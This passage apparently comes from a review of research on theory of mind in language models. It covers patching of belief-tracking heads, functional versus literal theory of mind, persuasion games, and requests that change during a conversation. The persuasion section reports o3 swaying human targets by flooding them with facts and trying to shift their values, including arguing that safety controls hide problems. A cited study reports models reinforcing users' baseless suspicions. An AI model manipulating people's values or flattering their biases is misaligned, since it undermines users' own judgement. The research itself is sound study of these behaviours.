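effect = (logit of B − logit of A, with the patch) − (logit of B − logit of A, without it)

Here A is the right answer to the unpatched prompt and B is the answer the patch should favour. For instance, if Elm Avenue (A) led Juniper Lane (B) by 6 points before the patch and by 2 afterwards, the effect would be −2 − (−6) = 4.

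In Qwen, which has 48 layers, the heads that responded to whether the belief was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that fetched the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two groups overlapped only slightly. When the researchers changed both the belief's status and the answer, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two separate tests, with a correlation of 0.98. Gemma's heads were split between the two tasks in the same way.

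The researchers then checked whether the same heads had large effects in each task. For the heads that detect an outdated representation, the correlation between effects in the belief and code tasks was 0.87, or 0.90 if negative effects counted as zero. It was 0.85 between photographs and code and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. The belief results were closer to those for Python lists than to those for photographs, which is hard to explain if the model relies on remembered stories about people leaving rooms.

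The same heads could still be doing different things in different tasks, so Sahin and colleagues steered 22 of them in Qwen. They took the average difference in the heads' activity between outdated and up-to-date photographs and applied it to the belief stories. This shifted the logits towards the other answer by 23.2 points, compared with 20.9 for a signal from the belief stories themselves and 15.6 for a signal from code. Shuffling the signals among the heads reduced the shifts to less than 1 point. Steering worked less well when signals were transferred in other directions between tasks. On photograph prompts, the signal from code had only 23% of the effect of the photographs' own signal, so the tasks share a mechanism, but the model doesn't handle them identically.

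In the stories, the outdated answer is always the place mentioned first, so these heads might simply signal position, like the "drink mentioned first" in Llama. The researchers tested this with code. In one set of programs, the heads' activity depended much more on whether a list was a copy than on positions in the prompt, but in another set it was more strongly associated with position. Patching still worked when the answer was in the same position in both programs, so its effect does not depend on a difference in position.

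How the early heads influence the later ones is less certain. Sahin and colleagues altered Qwen's activity just before the layers that fetch the answer, and the later heads shifted their attention between the truck's old and new locations as predicted. But the model switched to the other location in only 31% of stories where the character knew of the change and 5% of stories where the character did not. The signal is probably one of several influences on the answer.

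Sahin and colleagues conclude that the models solve these tasks with general-purpose parts, but do not rule out that other parts of the models are specific to beliefs. Their belief stories came from three templates with a single change in each. They did not test the models on what one character thinks another thinks, or on the more complicated stories where GPT-4o had scored 9%.

### The same comparison in human brains

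Neuroscientists use almost the same contrast to find the brain areas that people use for theory of mind. In the standard test, described in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, people in a scanner read stories about false beliefs and matched stories about outdated photographs, and answer a question after each. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* and *Taking common ground into account* both report more activity for beliefs than for photographs in several areas, including the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of each side of the brain.

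Sahin and colleagues contrast the early heads in Qwen with the right temporoparietal junction. They cite research in which patterns of activity in this brain region reflected what somebody believed, whether or not the belief was true. The early heads signal that a belief is out of date but not what the belief is.

People therefore seem to have something that the researchers did not find in the models. But a scan shows which brain areas are more active, while patching shows which model components change the answer. A brain area that is more active for beliefs could still do something that would also work for photographs. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* reports that earlier researchers had also linked the temporoparietal junction to non-mental perspectives. Young children also have trouble with the marble and its misleading replica, a task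 that involves no false belief, which suggests that people need some general ability to handle misleading representations.

### Users and their goals

An assistant deals with users more often than with characters like Alice or Noor. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of how stereotypes affect what models infer about users, probes for users' demographic groups reached 100% accuracy by the middle layers of every model tested. A label such as "older adult" may help a model guess what someone wants, but it is not a goal, and relying on it can easily lead the model to get an individual's goal wrong.

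*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) is closer to the question of goals because it studies what a user wants from a reply. The same message can come from a user who wants a frank evaluation or from one who mainly wants recognition. Probes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered this difference from the model's activity just before it replied, even on phrasings the probes had not seen. They also recovered it when both kinds of message contained an explicit request and only the content of the request differed. This is evidence that the model distinguished between two things a user might want from a reply, which a goal classifier could also do.

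Few studies look specifically at desires, and their results are weak. Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, call the mechanistic study of theory of mind in machines "underexplored". They gave two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, conversations in which people bargained over food, water and firewood. They then inserted the activity from one layer into a second copy of the same model and asked that copy how much each person wanted each item. Its accuracy was about 40% at best, no better than the baseline overall, and fell below 15% with activity from the deepest layers they tested. In conversations about persuasion, the results were mixed, with one clear improvement over the baseline. Li and colleagues conclude that the early layers encode what people believe, want and intend. But activity in early layers is still close to the original words, so the second copy may have inferred the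 desires itself from something like the text.

The evidence about a model's own plans is better. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way to a goal. Probes on the model's internal activity predicted its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. This does not show that the model could represent the route somebody else had in mind, or why they wanted to get there.

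The studies of beliefs include no equivalent test for goals, but an experiment could copy the design of the taco-truck stories. In one prompt, Alice drives to the truck because she is hungry. In another, she makes the same drive to return Bob's wallet. If she hears that the tacos have sold out, she should turn back only in the first. If patching some component between the prompts changed only the model's prediction of how she responds to that news, that component would represent the reason for her trip.

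### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to judge how much understanding such mechanisms show. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they describe three tiers of understanding.

Conceptual understanding means connecting different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified this pattern and asked about the model's physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects such concepts into facts, and can include tracking them as they change. Othello-GPT, a small model, learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could read the state of every square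 from its activity, and when researchers altered this internal board, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that connects them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small model that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned to treat numbers as rotations of a circle and could do sums it had never seen.

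Under this scheme, what probes find about users belongs at most to the first tier, because a label such as "older adult" groups many different cues. It belongs there only if the label affects the model's output, which a probe alone cannot show. Tracking Alice's belief belongs to the second tier, because the model has to keep her version of the truck's location separate from the current one. The heads that detect outdated representations arguably belong to the third, because they apply one distinction to beliefs, photographs and lists. But the principle behind this distinction is about records that go out of date, and a principle about minds would have to connect what Alice believes and wants with what she does.

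Beckmann and Queloz also warn that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel. For example, to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. In logic problems, other researchers found a circuit that correctly followed the form of an argument, but circuits that responded to whether the argument's statements sounded plausible overrode it. Models that track beliefs well in one story fail when a detail changes, possibly because a shortcut similarly overrides their belief-tracking mechanism.

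### Can general parts amount to a grasp of minds?

A defender of the pattern-matching view can accept every result about Alice and still deny that the model understands anything about minds. Alice goes to Elm Avenue because she wants tacos and believes the truck is there. If the mechanism treats her belief like an old photograph of the truck, it leaves out what makes it a belief, which is that it combines with what she wants to produce an action. The model correctly answers where she would go, but in these stories she always goes where she thinks the truck is, so the model can answer without using any information about what she wants.

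A defender of the working-model view can reply that any understanding has to consist of parts that do not themselves understand anything. The inverse planner for the woman in the corridor used a route-finding procedure that could also direct a delivery van. It modelled her goals because of how it connected routes with goals and actions, and nobody objected that route-finding was not specific to minds. Beliefs and photographs can both go out of date, so a system that uses one mechanism for both has found a real similarity. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports suggestive evidence that language models use some of the same machinery for theory of mind and for working out what speakers mean. It doesn't matter much either that models learn by predicting the next token. Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple training objective does not show that the result of training is simple.

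The reply refutes the claim that general parts cannot form a model of a mind. It does not show that they form one in Qwen, because the researchers found the part that handles outdated information but did not look for parts that connect beliefs with desires. The results are still evidence against the idea that these models only recall familiar stories, and therefore against the strongest form of the pattern-matching view.

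These findings may not carry over to the leading models of late 2026. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B are older and far less capable, and outside researchers cannot patch commercial models whose developers keep the internals private. A more capable model might have developed parts specific to minds, or it might use the same general parts more reliably, and researchers could not tell which from its answers alone.

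## Whether predicting people carries over to dealing with them

Researchers can also test a model without looking inside it, by observing how it responds to people and other programs. These tests are closer to everyday use, where it matters whether an assistant acts on the information it has about its user.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory of mind tests for language models don't show whether a model that can predict people can also deal with them. The tests measure literal theory of mind, which is the ability to state or predict what another agent believes, wants or will do, but users need functional theory of mind, which is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to what another agent believes, wants or does. Psychologists can often test only prediction, because a person who can predict what somebody will do normally acts on that prediction.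 Riemer and colleagues think nobody can assume this of a language model.

### Predicting Rock and not playing Paper

In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. Anyone who noticed that the opponent always played Rock would play Paper from then on. The researchers also had the model predict the opponent's moves, to compare its predictions with its play.

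They measured play by regret, which is how much less the model earned than the best possible player would have:

regret per round = (best player's total − model's total) / number of rounds

A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always wins has a regret of 0, and one who moves at random has a regret of about 1. Meta's Llama-2-70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97, so it scored little more than a random player. If it had always chosen the move that beat its own prediction, its regret would have been 0.05. A simple program that counted the opponent's past moves and learned from its rewards had a regret of 0.08.

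In Rock, Paper, Scissors, playing all three moves equally often protects against a clever opponent because nobody can exploit it. Some researchers would recommend such play to AI systems in general. Riemer and colleagues reply that assistants mostly deal with people, who don't play perfectly, and that a system loses a lot by ignoring how its actual partner behaves. If an opponent has played Rock fifty times in a row, caution doesn't justify continuing to play all three moves equally often instead of choosing Paper.

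Including the opponent's actual next move in the prompt helped less than one might expect. Llama-3-70B still had a regret of 0.24, nearly three times that of the counting program. This complicates the argument, because a player who knows the opponent will play Rock and doesn't play Paper has not misunderstood the opponent. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models struggle to reason over a long record of earlier rounds, which would be a general weakness rather than one specific to understanding people.

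A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 reversed the pattern. It predicted the fixed opponent's moves only 64% of the time, but its regret was 0.07, slightly better than the counting program's. It did much worse in the same game, with a regret of 0.91, when the opponent's moves depended on the model's. A system's prediction score therefore doesn't prove whether it will play well or badly.

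Beating an opponent who always plays Rock is not evidence of understanding either, because the counting program can do it too. Riemer and colleagues accept this, and they define functional theory of mind only by what a system achieves with a partner, without requiring any model of the partner's mind. They also accept that literal theory of mind is enough for some uses, such as advising a person who then makes the decision.

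### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

A similar gap can appear before a system deals with anyone. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compares questions about a character's state of mind with questions about what follows from it. Both test literal theory of mind, because the model only reads a story and answers. In such a story, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The questions are whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will buy it, and whether buying it would be reasonable.

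Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about states of mind, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about reasonableness. Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The model was therefore making a systematic error, probably by predicting what the shopper would do if she knew what the reader knows. Saxena and colleagues found errors of this sort when they read through the failures.

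The researchers consider two explanations. The model may lack the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or it may have that reasoning but use it only when prompted. A reminder of the character's state of mind raised the score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. These gains partly support the second explanation. But when the researchers instead gave the model a worked example, its score on behaviour rose to 66.0% while its score on reasonableness fell to 14.0%. If the model had only been failing to use information it had about the shopper, both scores should have risen.

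The size of the gap also depends on the test. It ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across three models on these stories, but was under 9 points on another set. The models had 7 to 20 billion parameters, so leading models may not have this problem. Saxena and colleagues cite clinical research on people with a similar problem, who can identify what others believe but have trouble using this to predict what those others will do.

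### A game of selective persuasion

Teachers, negotiators and swindlers try to change what other people believe, as well as adapting to it. Planning theory of mind means using a causal model of someone's mind to plan how to change what they believe, want or do. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed a game to test it in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that used the game with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

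A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. In one version the proposals concern AI policy, and each may affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five.

Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, and the target wants safety, speed and trust to increase. Each proposal gains a point for every increase the target knows about and loses one for every decrease. At the start, C might have 1 point and A and B none, so the target prefers C. If the persuader mentions that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, A has 1 point and the others have none, so the target switches to A. But if the persuader also mentions that B would increase both speed and trust, B has 2 points and the target chooses B.

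In every game, the persuader can win only by telling the target two particular facts and withholding two others, so revealing everything or nothing loses. Which facts to tell and which to withhold depends on what the target already knows and wants.

In half the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other half it had to find out by asking. The target in the first experiment was a program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It answered questions about its knowledge and values truthfully but volunteered nothing. It changed its choice only if the facts it had learned made another proposal better, so flattery and eloquence had no effect.

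Luck was not much use against the bot. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are fatal and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals a random fact n times, possibly repeating some, the probability of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both fatal facts. The part in brackets is the probability that both necessary facts then turn up. The result is highest when n is 6, at about 7.5%.

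When o3 could see the bot's knowledge and values, it won 65% of its games, compared with 6% when it had to find them out. The 124 human participants won 22% of their games with this information and 29% without it, so they gained nothing from seeing it. They did significantly better than o3 without the information and much worse with it. Individual results varied widely, with a few people winning every game and many never winning.

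In the conversations, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed more facts, which may explain why it did so badly. With the bot's mind hidden, people asked an average of 6.1 questions a game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. By the formula, someone who revealed five random facts would win about 7% of the time, so o3's questions seem to have gained it nothing. Someone who revealed two or three random facts would win only 2% to 5% of the time, far less often than people won.

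### Persuading people

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. Each target received a set of values to act on and a bonus for choosing the proposal that best served those values. In the third, the targets used their own values, which Moore and colleagues had estimated with a survey. Persuaders could now also win by changing what a target cared about.

| Target | o3, target's mind shown | People, target's mind shown | o3, target's mind hidden | People, target's mind hidden |
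|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 65% | 22% | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 66% | 35% | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 54% | 43% | 37% |

With human targets, o3 was significantly more persuasive than people when it could see what the target knew and wanted. Without that information, its lead was not statistically significant in either experiment, but it no longer failed, even though it asked very few questions. In the experiment with assigned values, it asked an average of 0.4 questions a game without that information and still won half the time.

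The samples were small. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of the 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of the 422 in the third because the target's first choice did not fit the target's own values. They excluded others because the players did not finish. The 94% comes from 18 games. When the researchers relaxed the exclusions, o3's advantage over people in that condition remained significant, but its improvement from the hidden to the shown condition did not.

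To find out how o3 was winning, Moore and colleagues worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the second experiment, where minds were hidden, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games. The human persuaders' disclosures would also have persuaded it in only 2%, although they had won 34% of their games. So neither o3 nor the people won by choosing the right facts.

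The human targets chose sensibly. They made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, and an equally good one in another 20%. In a tie, the bot always kept its original choice, while a person might give way to a persuader who obviously wanted something else. In the remaining 19%, the person's choice served their assigned values better than the bot's would have, because some games had an outcome that suited both players. People also volunteered information, since a target who asks which option is best for the environment reveals what they value.

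In the third experiment, o3 revealed about five facts a game, whether or not it could see the target's mind. It also seems to have tried to change what targets valued. In one conversation, it argued that strict safety controls often hide problems. Whether an AI system should influence people this way is a separate question from whether it understands them.

Moore and colleagues conclude that a system can persuade people without modelling their minds. They think people have a causal model of other minds and use it when they have to, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves. Familiar arguments and many facts are often enough to persuade a person, but they are not enough to persuade the bot.

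*The Hidden Puppet Master*, a study of AI advice shaped by hidden incentives, gives some reason to treat persuasion and understanding as separate abilities. It measured how far users' beliefs shifted in 1,035 conversations with language models. Leading models' predictions of these shifts had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the real ones and were consistently too small. A persuader with a good causal model of its listeners should predict the shifts better, though human persuaders might also find this hard.

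### Why o3 failed against the bot

The claim that o3 has no causal model of minds rests mainly on its 6% score against the bot. Moore and colleagues concede that other weaknesses could explain this score. o3 may plan poorly over several steps, or lose track of who knows what. It may also rely on people offering relevant information without being asked, as they ordinarily do in conversation. The bot didn't do this, and o3 learned from text written mostly by people who do. The program that sorted each message into questions and disclosures also made some errors.

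The 65% also fits poorly with Moore and colleagues' interpretation. To choose the right two facts, o3 had to work out what the bot would prefer if it learned each of them, which is the sort of question a causal model is used to answer. They think o3 could have matched facts to the bot's preferences, using the rule of thumb that targets choose whatever suits them best. But B's advantages also match those preferences, and mentioning them loses the game. The rule of thumb is also very close to the principle theory-theorists say people use to understand each other, that people do what they think will get them what they want.

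It seems more accurate to say that o3 could reason from a target's beliefs and values to its choice but was bad at finding out what they were. Moore and colleagues suggest something similar when they divide the task into eliciting information and computing which facts to reveal. Their finding is important on either reading, because users rarely state at the start what they know and want.

### Changing beliefs through action

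o3 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones have done better on a related task. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had six models produce beliefs in simulated characters without talking them round. A model could move characters between rooms, move objects and change an object's state. To make Liam believe wrongly that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for instance, it could let him see the machine there, send him out and then move it. Harder tasks concerned what one character believed about another's beliefs, or combined up to three such goals.

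OpenAI's GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions, to compare acting with answering. A model passed the question version only if it answered every question correctly. On tasks that involved a false belief, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84% of the question versions but completed only 34% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 81% and completed 48%. Both models are much stronger than Llama-2, yet their literal theory of mind was clearly better than their functional theory of mind.

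GPT-5 did not have this gap. It passed 77% of the question versions and completed 80% of the tasks, including 74 tasks whose question versions it had failed. Slater and colleagues cannot explain this, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make the task format easier for them. GPT-5's scores also varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, although the underlying tasks were the same. A system with one general method for working out who believes what should not be affected much by the setting.

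The characters in these tasks had no goals of their own and did whatever the model told them. The model also didn't have to discover their beliefs, because it could infer them from who had been in which room. GPT-5's success should therefore be compared with o3's 65%, and does not show that GPT-5 would have done better than o3 in the test where o3 scored 6%.

### Opponents whose beliefs are known

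Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on this difficulty. The game was hide-and-seek with two hiding places, in which the seeker wins a round by choosing the same place as the hider. The opponents were programs that learn from earlier rounds, and the more sophisticated ones also account for how the player is learning about them. Because the researchers specified how each program forms its expectations, they could look up those expectations before every move.

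Researchers gave GPT-5.4 records of earlier rounds and asked how likely the opponent thought the player was to choose a certain place. Its answers were typically off by about 16 percentage points, while answering 50% every time would have been off by about 11. In a separate test, the researchers told the model what the opponent really believed, and it chose the best available move 52 times out of 54, up from 36 without that information. Beliefs shuffled between rounds helped much less, so the model was using the content of the beliefs it was given.

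GPT-5.4 could also follow the reasoning when it had the rules. When told exactly how an opponent updates its beliefs, it calculated the probability of the opponent's next move almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases. But it could not reliably infer an opponent's beliefs from how the opponent had played. o3 had the same weakness with the bot, although it is an older model and the game was very different.

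Winning more games does not show that a model judges its opponents' beliefs accurately. Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. As seeker against one of the more sophisticated opponents, it went from losing 13.5 points a match to winning 2.3. Another version had similar training but also wrote out its expectations before moving. It won more too, but its reports of what opponents believed were still less accurate than giving the same guess every time. Inaccurate estimates can still lead to good moves because, with only two places to choose from, a player who thinks the opponent is 51% likely to hide in the first will make the same move as one who thinks it is 95% likely. For the same reason, GPT-5's good results in the games that Sohail and colleagues used may not show that it judged its opponents' beliefs accurately.

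The test with supplied beliefs used only six matches, which limits the evidence it provides. A person who played the game well might also be just as bad at putting a number on an opponent's expectations, so it would be useful to know how people do on the same questions.

### Coordinating without talking

Two players who want the same outcome still have to work out what each other knows. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two language models each receive a profession and the same four words, and have to choose the same word without communicating. Suppose they are a chef and a gardener, and the words are "knife", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "herbs" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the chef knows, both should choose "spade", since the gardener has no reason to choose anything else and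 the chef can anticipate this. If neither knows, "time" is the safest choice because it has nothing to do with either profession.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time when both players knew or when only one did. When only one player knew, most of the other 13 models made that choice in 20% to 30% of games, usually because the player who knew didn't take into account that the other didn't. When neither knew, most models failed, and even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. Rocca and colleagues found that many failures came from models confusing their own knowledge with their partner's.

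Gemini's success is impressive, but the test used only ten sets of professions and words. Gemini 3.1 Pro had generated them itself, which may have made the intended choice more obvious to it than to other models. The expected answers also depend on both players reasoning well. A chef who suspected that the gardener would overthink the problem might reasonably choose differently.

### Whether training can close the gap

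A system that fails to use what it knows might learn to use it through practice. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three games in which players talk, coordinate with teammates and work out one another's hidden roles. Its win rate against the much larger Gemma-3-27B rose from 33% to 81%. Changing the prompt instead of training the model added only about 6 percentage points.

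On three games it was not trained on, its share of wins rose from 39% to 54%. This smaller gain is more informative because it cannot come from learning the tactics of a particular game. It is consistent with a better grasp of what other players know and want, but also with more general habits, such as speaking less freely or paying closer attention to the rules. The hide-and-seek experiments show why the number of wins cannot separate these explanations.

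### Inferring a motive from one side of the story

None of these tests asked a model to work out why someone was acting a certain way. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* describes a test that does, based on a common use of chatbots. A user complains about a colleague and wants to know what the colleague is trying to do. The assistant has only the user's version of events.

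The researchers simulate the situation with AI agents. They give one character a hidden motive and have it interact with several others, including one who represents the user. The user's character then tells the assistant what happened, and the assistant has to infer the motive. Because the researchers chose the motive, they know whether the assistant is right. They can also make the user more confident or more insecure and see how this affects the assistant's judgement.

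*AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study that tested 12 language models. The models identified the motive behind someone's behavior much more accurately when they could see the events themselves than when they had only the user's account. They did worse still when the account was clearly biased. In some cases, a model agreed with and reinforced a suspicion that had no basis in the events.

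Some loss of accuracy is inevitable, even for a human friend, because the user's account contains less information than the events themselves. But the models often needed more detail than people did to reach the right answer. Unlike the reader of a fixed story, the models could also ask questions. If an employee says that a colleague keeps criticising his work, a good listener would ask what the colleague said, and might discover that the criticism was meant to help.

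Longer conversations did not reliably improve the models' judgement. The models tended to stay consistent with what they had said earlier, so an early mistake could grow stronger as the conversation went on. This suggests that the extra evidence from interaction helps only a listener who looks for facts that could prove the first impression wrong, and who gives up that impression when they do. o3 had a similar difficulty with the rational bot, where it could get answers by asking but made little use of them.

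In this test, language models acted out motives they had been assigned, and these stayed the same throughout, unlike the motives of users who revise their requests as they go. A real colleague may also have several motives at once, or be unsure of them. Models that misjudge a single fixed motive would probably do worse with such a colleague, but a simulated character might also express its motive less clearly than a person would.

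## Whether AI systems keep up when a person changes their goal

Suppose the woman in the corridor takes two steps left, towards goal A, and then one step right. The inverse planner has so far assumed that her goal stays the same, so the step right cancels out one of the steps left, and the probability that she wants A falls from 98% to 88%. The planner treats her last step as a slip, but someone watching might think she had changed her mind.

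The planner can allow for this by assuming some chance, say 20%, that she switches goals before each new step. It then adjusts its estimate before taking the step into account:

P(A) before the step = 0.8 × P(A) + 0.2 × P(B)

After her first step left, the probability of A is 0.88, as before. She might then switch goals, which lowers it to 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 0.73. Her second step left raises it to 0.95, and the chance of another switch lowers it to 0.77. When she steps right, the score is 0.77 × 0.12 for A and 0.23 × 0.88 for B. Dividing A's score by the total gives a probability of 0.31. A second step right lowers it to 0.08, while the planner that assumes a fixed goal is still at 0.5.

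People seem to reason more like the planner that allows switching. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, its estimates matched people's ratings better than the fixed-goal planner's did. But its estimates depend on the assumed chance of a switch. If that chance is 5% instead of 20%, A is still the most likely goal after the step right, at about 64%. And if the woman only stepped back to let somebody pass, the planner that expects frequent switches misjudges her goal. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes the same dilemma for AI systems that follow one person over time. A system that adapts quickly may mistake a passing fluctuation for a lasting pattern, while one that adapts slowly may keep an outdated expectation.

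The planner that allows switching can infer that her goal has probably changed, but not why. She may have heard that the door to A is locked, in which case she would turn round again if someone opened it. She may have remembered that a friend is waiting at B, in which case opening the door would make no difference. Or she may be going back for her coat and want neither A nor B. The planner can't infer that she wants her coat, because it can only move probability between the goals on its list. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) similarly argues that programs that learn to predict people's movements from records of where they have been can't answer causal questions unless they represent people's beliefs and desires. The paper proposes a model that has both as separate variables, so a researcher can ask what someone would do if they believed a place was closed.

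Fixed lists have also limited conversational systems. Dialogue state tracking, an established technique for following what a user wants, usually sorts the state of a conversation into predefined categories. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as poorly suited to goals that evolve as people talk. A language model doesn't have this limitation, because it can work with any goal a user can put into words.

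### Requests that change during a conversation

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested how well language models follow three kinds of change in a user's request. The user may add a detail late, for example by asking for a restaurant in New York and then mentioning that they are vegan. They may revise a detail, such as by asking for Brooklyn instead. Or they may switch to a related task, such as booking a table once the model has found a restaurant.

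Such conversations are usually hard to mark, because the right answer depends on everything the user has said. Tack and colleagues avoided this by making the user's final request an existing problem with a known answer. A language model then invented earlier tasks for the user to move on from and wrong details for the user to correct. These earlier turns didn't change the final problem, so its known answer still applied.

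In the main experiment, each kind of change happened twice, for a total of six changes over up to seven messages. The table gives results for four of the nine models on school mathematics and software repair.

| Model | Maths, single message | Maths, six changes | Coding, single message | Coding, six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% | 80.5% | 86% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | 82.0% | 86% | 84% |
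| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% | 78.5% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0% | 82.0% | 72% | 0% |

The fall in mathematics is striking because the problems are so easy for these models. The coding results are harder to interpret. There were only 50 coding tasks, so Gemini's fall amounts to one task. GPT 5.1 scored zero mostly because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per message searching through files. DeepSeek, whose coding score did not fall, had a limit of 200. However, its score on information-search tasks fell from 36% to 15%.

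Some kinds of change were harder than others. On the mathematics problems, GPT 5.5 scored 97.0% when the user only revised details, 96.0% when the user only revealed them late, and 87.5% when the user switched tasks. Models did even worse when the user changed or added details after a switch, because they then had to combine what still applied from the earlier task with what was new. A system that kept answering the first request would have failed badly on revised details too, so these results do not fit the crudest version of the pattern-matching view.

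### Knowing the request and still getting it wrong

A model may answer wrongly because it has lost track of what the user wants, or because it fails to act on a request it has identified correctly. To separate these, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request after every message in the mathematics conversations. It was right 96% of the time when the user revised details twice but only 82% when the user switched tasks twice, so losing track is part of the problem.

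It is probably not the whole problem. In another experiment, the researchers restated the full current request in every message after the first. This raised GPT 5.5's score on database questions with task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the model received the same questions in a single message. The remaining gap is only five questions out of 100, so this result alone would be weak evidence.

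*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger gap. The study simulated users who add, replace and withdraw requirements before asking for a final answer. Some requirements were decoys, which the user introduced and later dropped. The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would change whether the answer was right, so a model that followed outdated instructions would lose marks. Eight models completed 58% to 64% of 125 tasks perfectly when they received the final request in one message, but 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations.

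Long conversations are difficult in themselves, so Zhang and colleagues also tested some in which the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed it. The average score, which included partial credit, was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for conversations with the same number of messages but a changing request. Most of the loss therefore came from the changes rather than the length.

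The researchers then told Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B exactly what the user's final request was, just before it answered. On a set of medium difficulty, this raised its average score from 0.367 to 0.549, less than halfway to the 0.778 it scored with a single message. The model no longer had to identify what the user wanted, so much of its failure must have come from not carrying out the request correctly.

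The old conversation remained in the model's context, including the outdated requirements and whatever the model had concluded from them. If a user first says that a holiday must cost under £500, the model may rule out flying. When the user raises the limit to £2,000, the model may acknowledge the new limit but still plan a journey by coach, because the decision not to fly remains in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such leftover conclusions are one reason summarising the conversation did not reliably help. Llama-3-70B showed a similar failure in rock-paper-scissors, where it often did not play the winning move even when the prompt included its opponent's next move.

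Zhang and colleagues also built a program that keeps a list of current requirements and deletes any conclusion that depended on a dropped one. It raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. But in a separate comparison, having the model recap the conversation did about as well with the same amount of computation, so the gain may not come from the list itself.

In tasks where the model acted in a simulated service, such as food delivery, restating the full request near the end removed the loss in partial credit that the changes had caused. Knowing the request seems to have been enough to recover that credit in these tasks. Zhang and colleagues also read through the failures and found that models often did drop requirements that the user had withdrawn. In tasks that involved calling software functions, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place. A model that does this has registered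 the change but made a clerical error, which is little evidence about whether it understands people.

Neither study compares the models with people, who would also make mistakes after thirty messages of additions and withdrawals. The tested models are also older than the leading models of December 2026.

Another remedy is to show users the goals the system has inferred. Coscia and colleagues built a chat interface that lists the goals inferred from the conversation and marks whether each reply serves them. In a writing task with 20 participants, people who used it spent less time and effort reaching their goals than people with an ordinary chat window. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but users then have to do part of the work of keeping the system up to date.

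### Mental states that develop over several scenes

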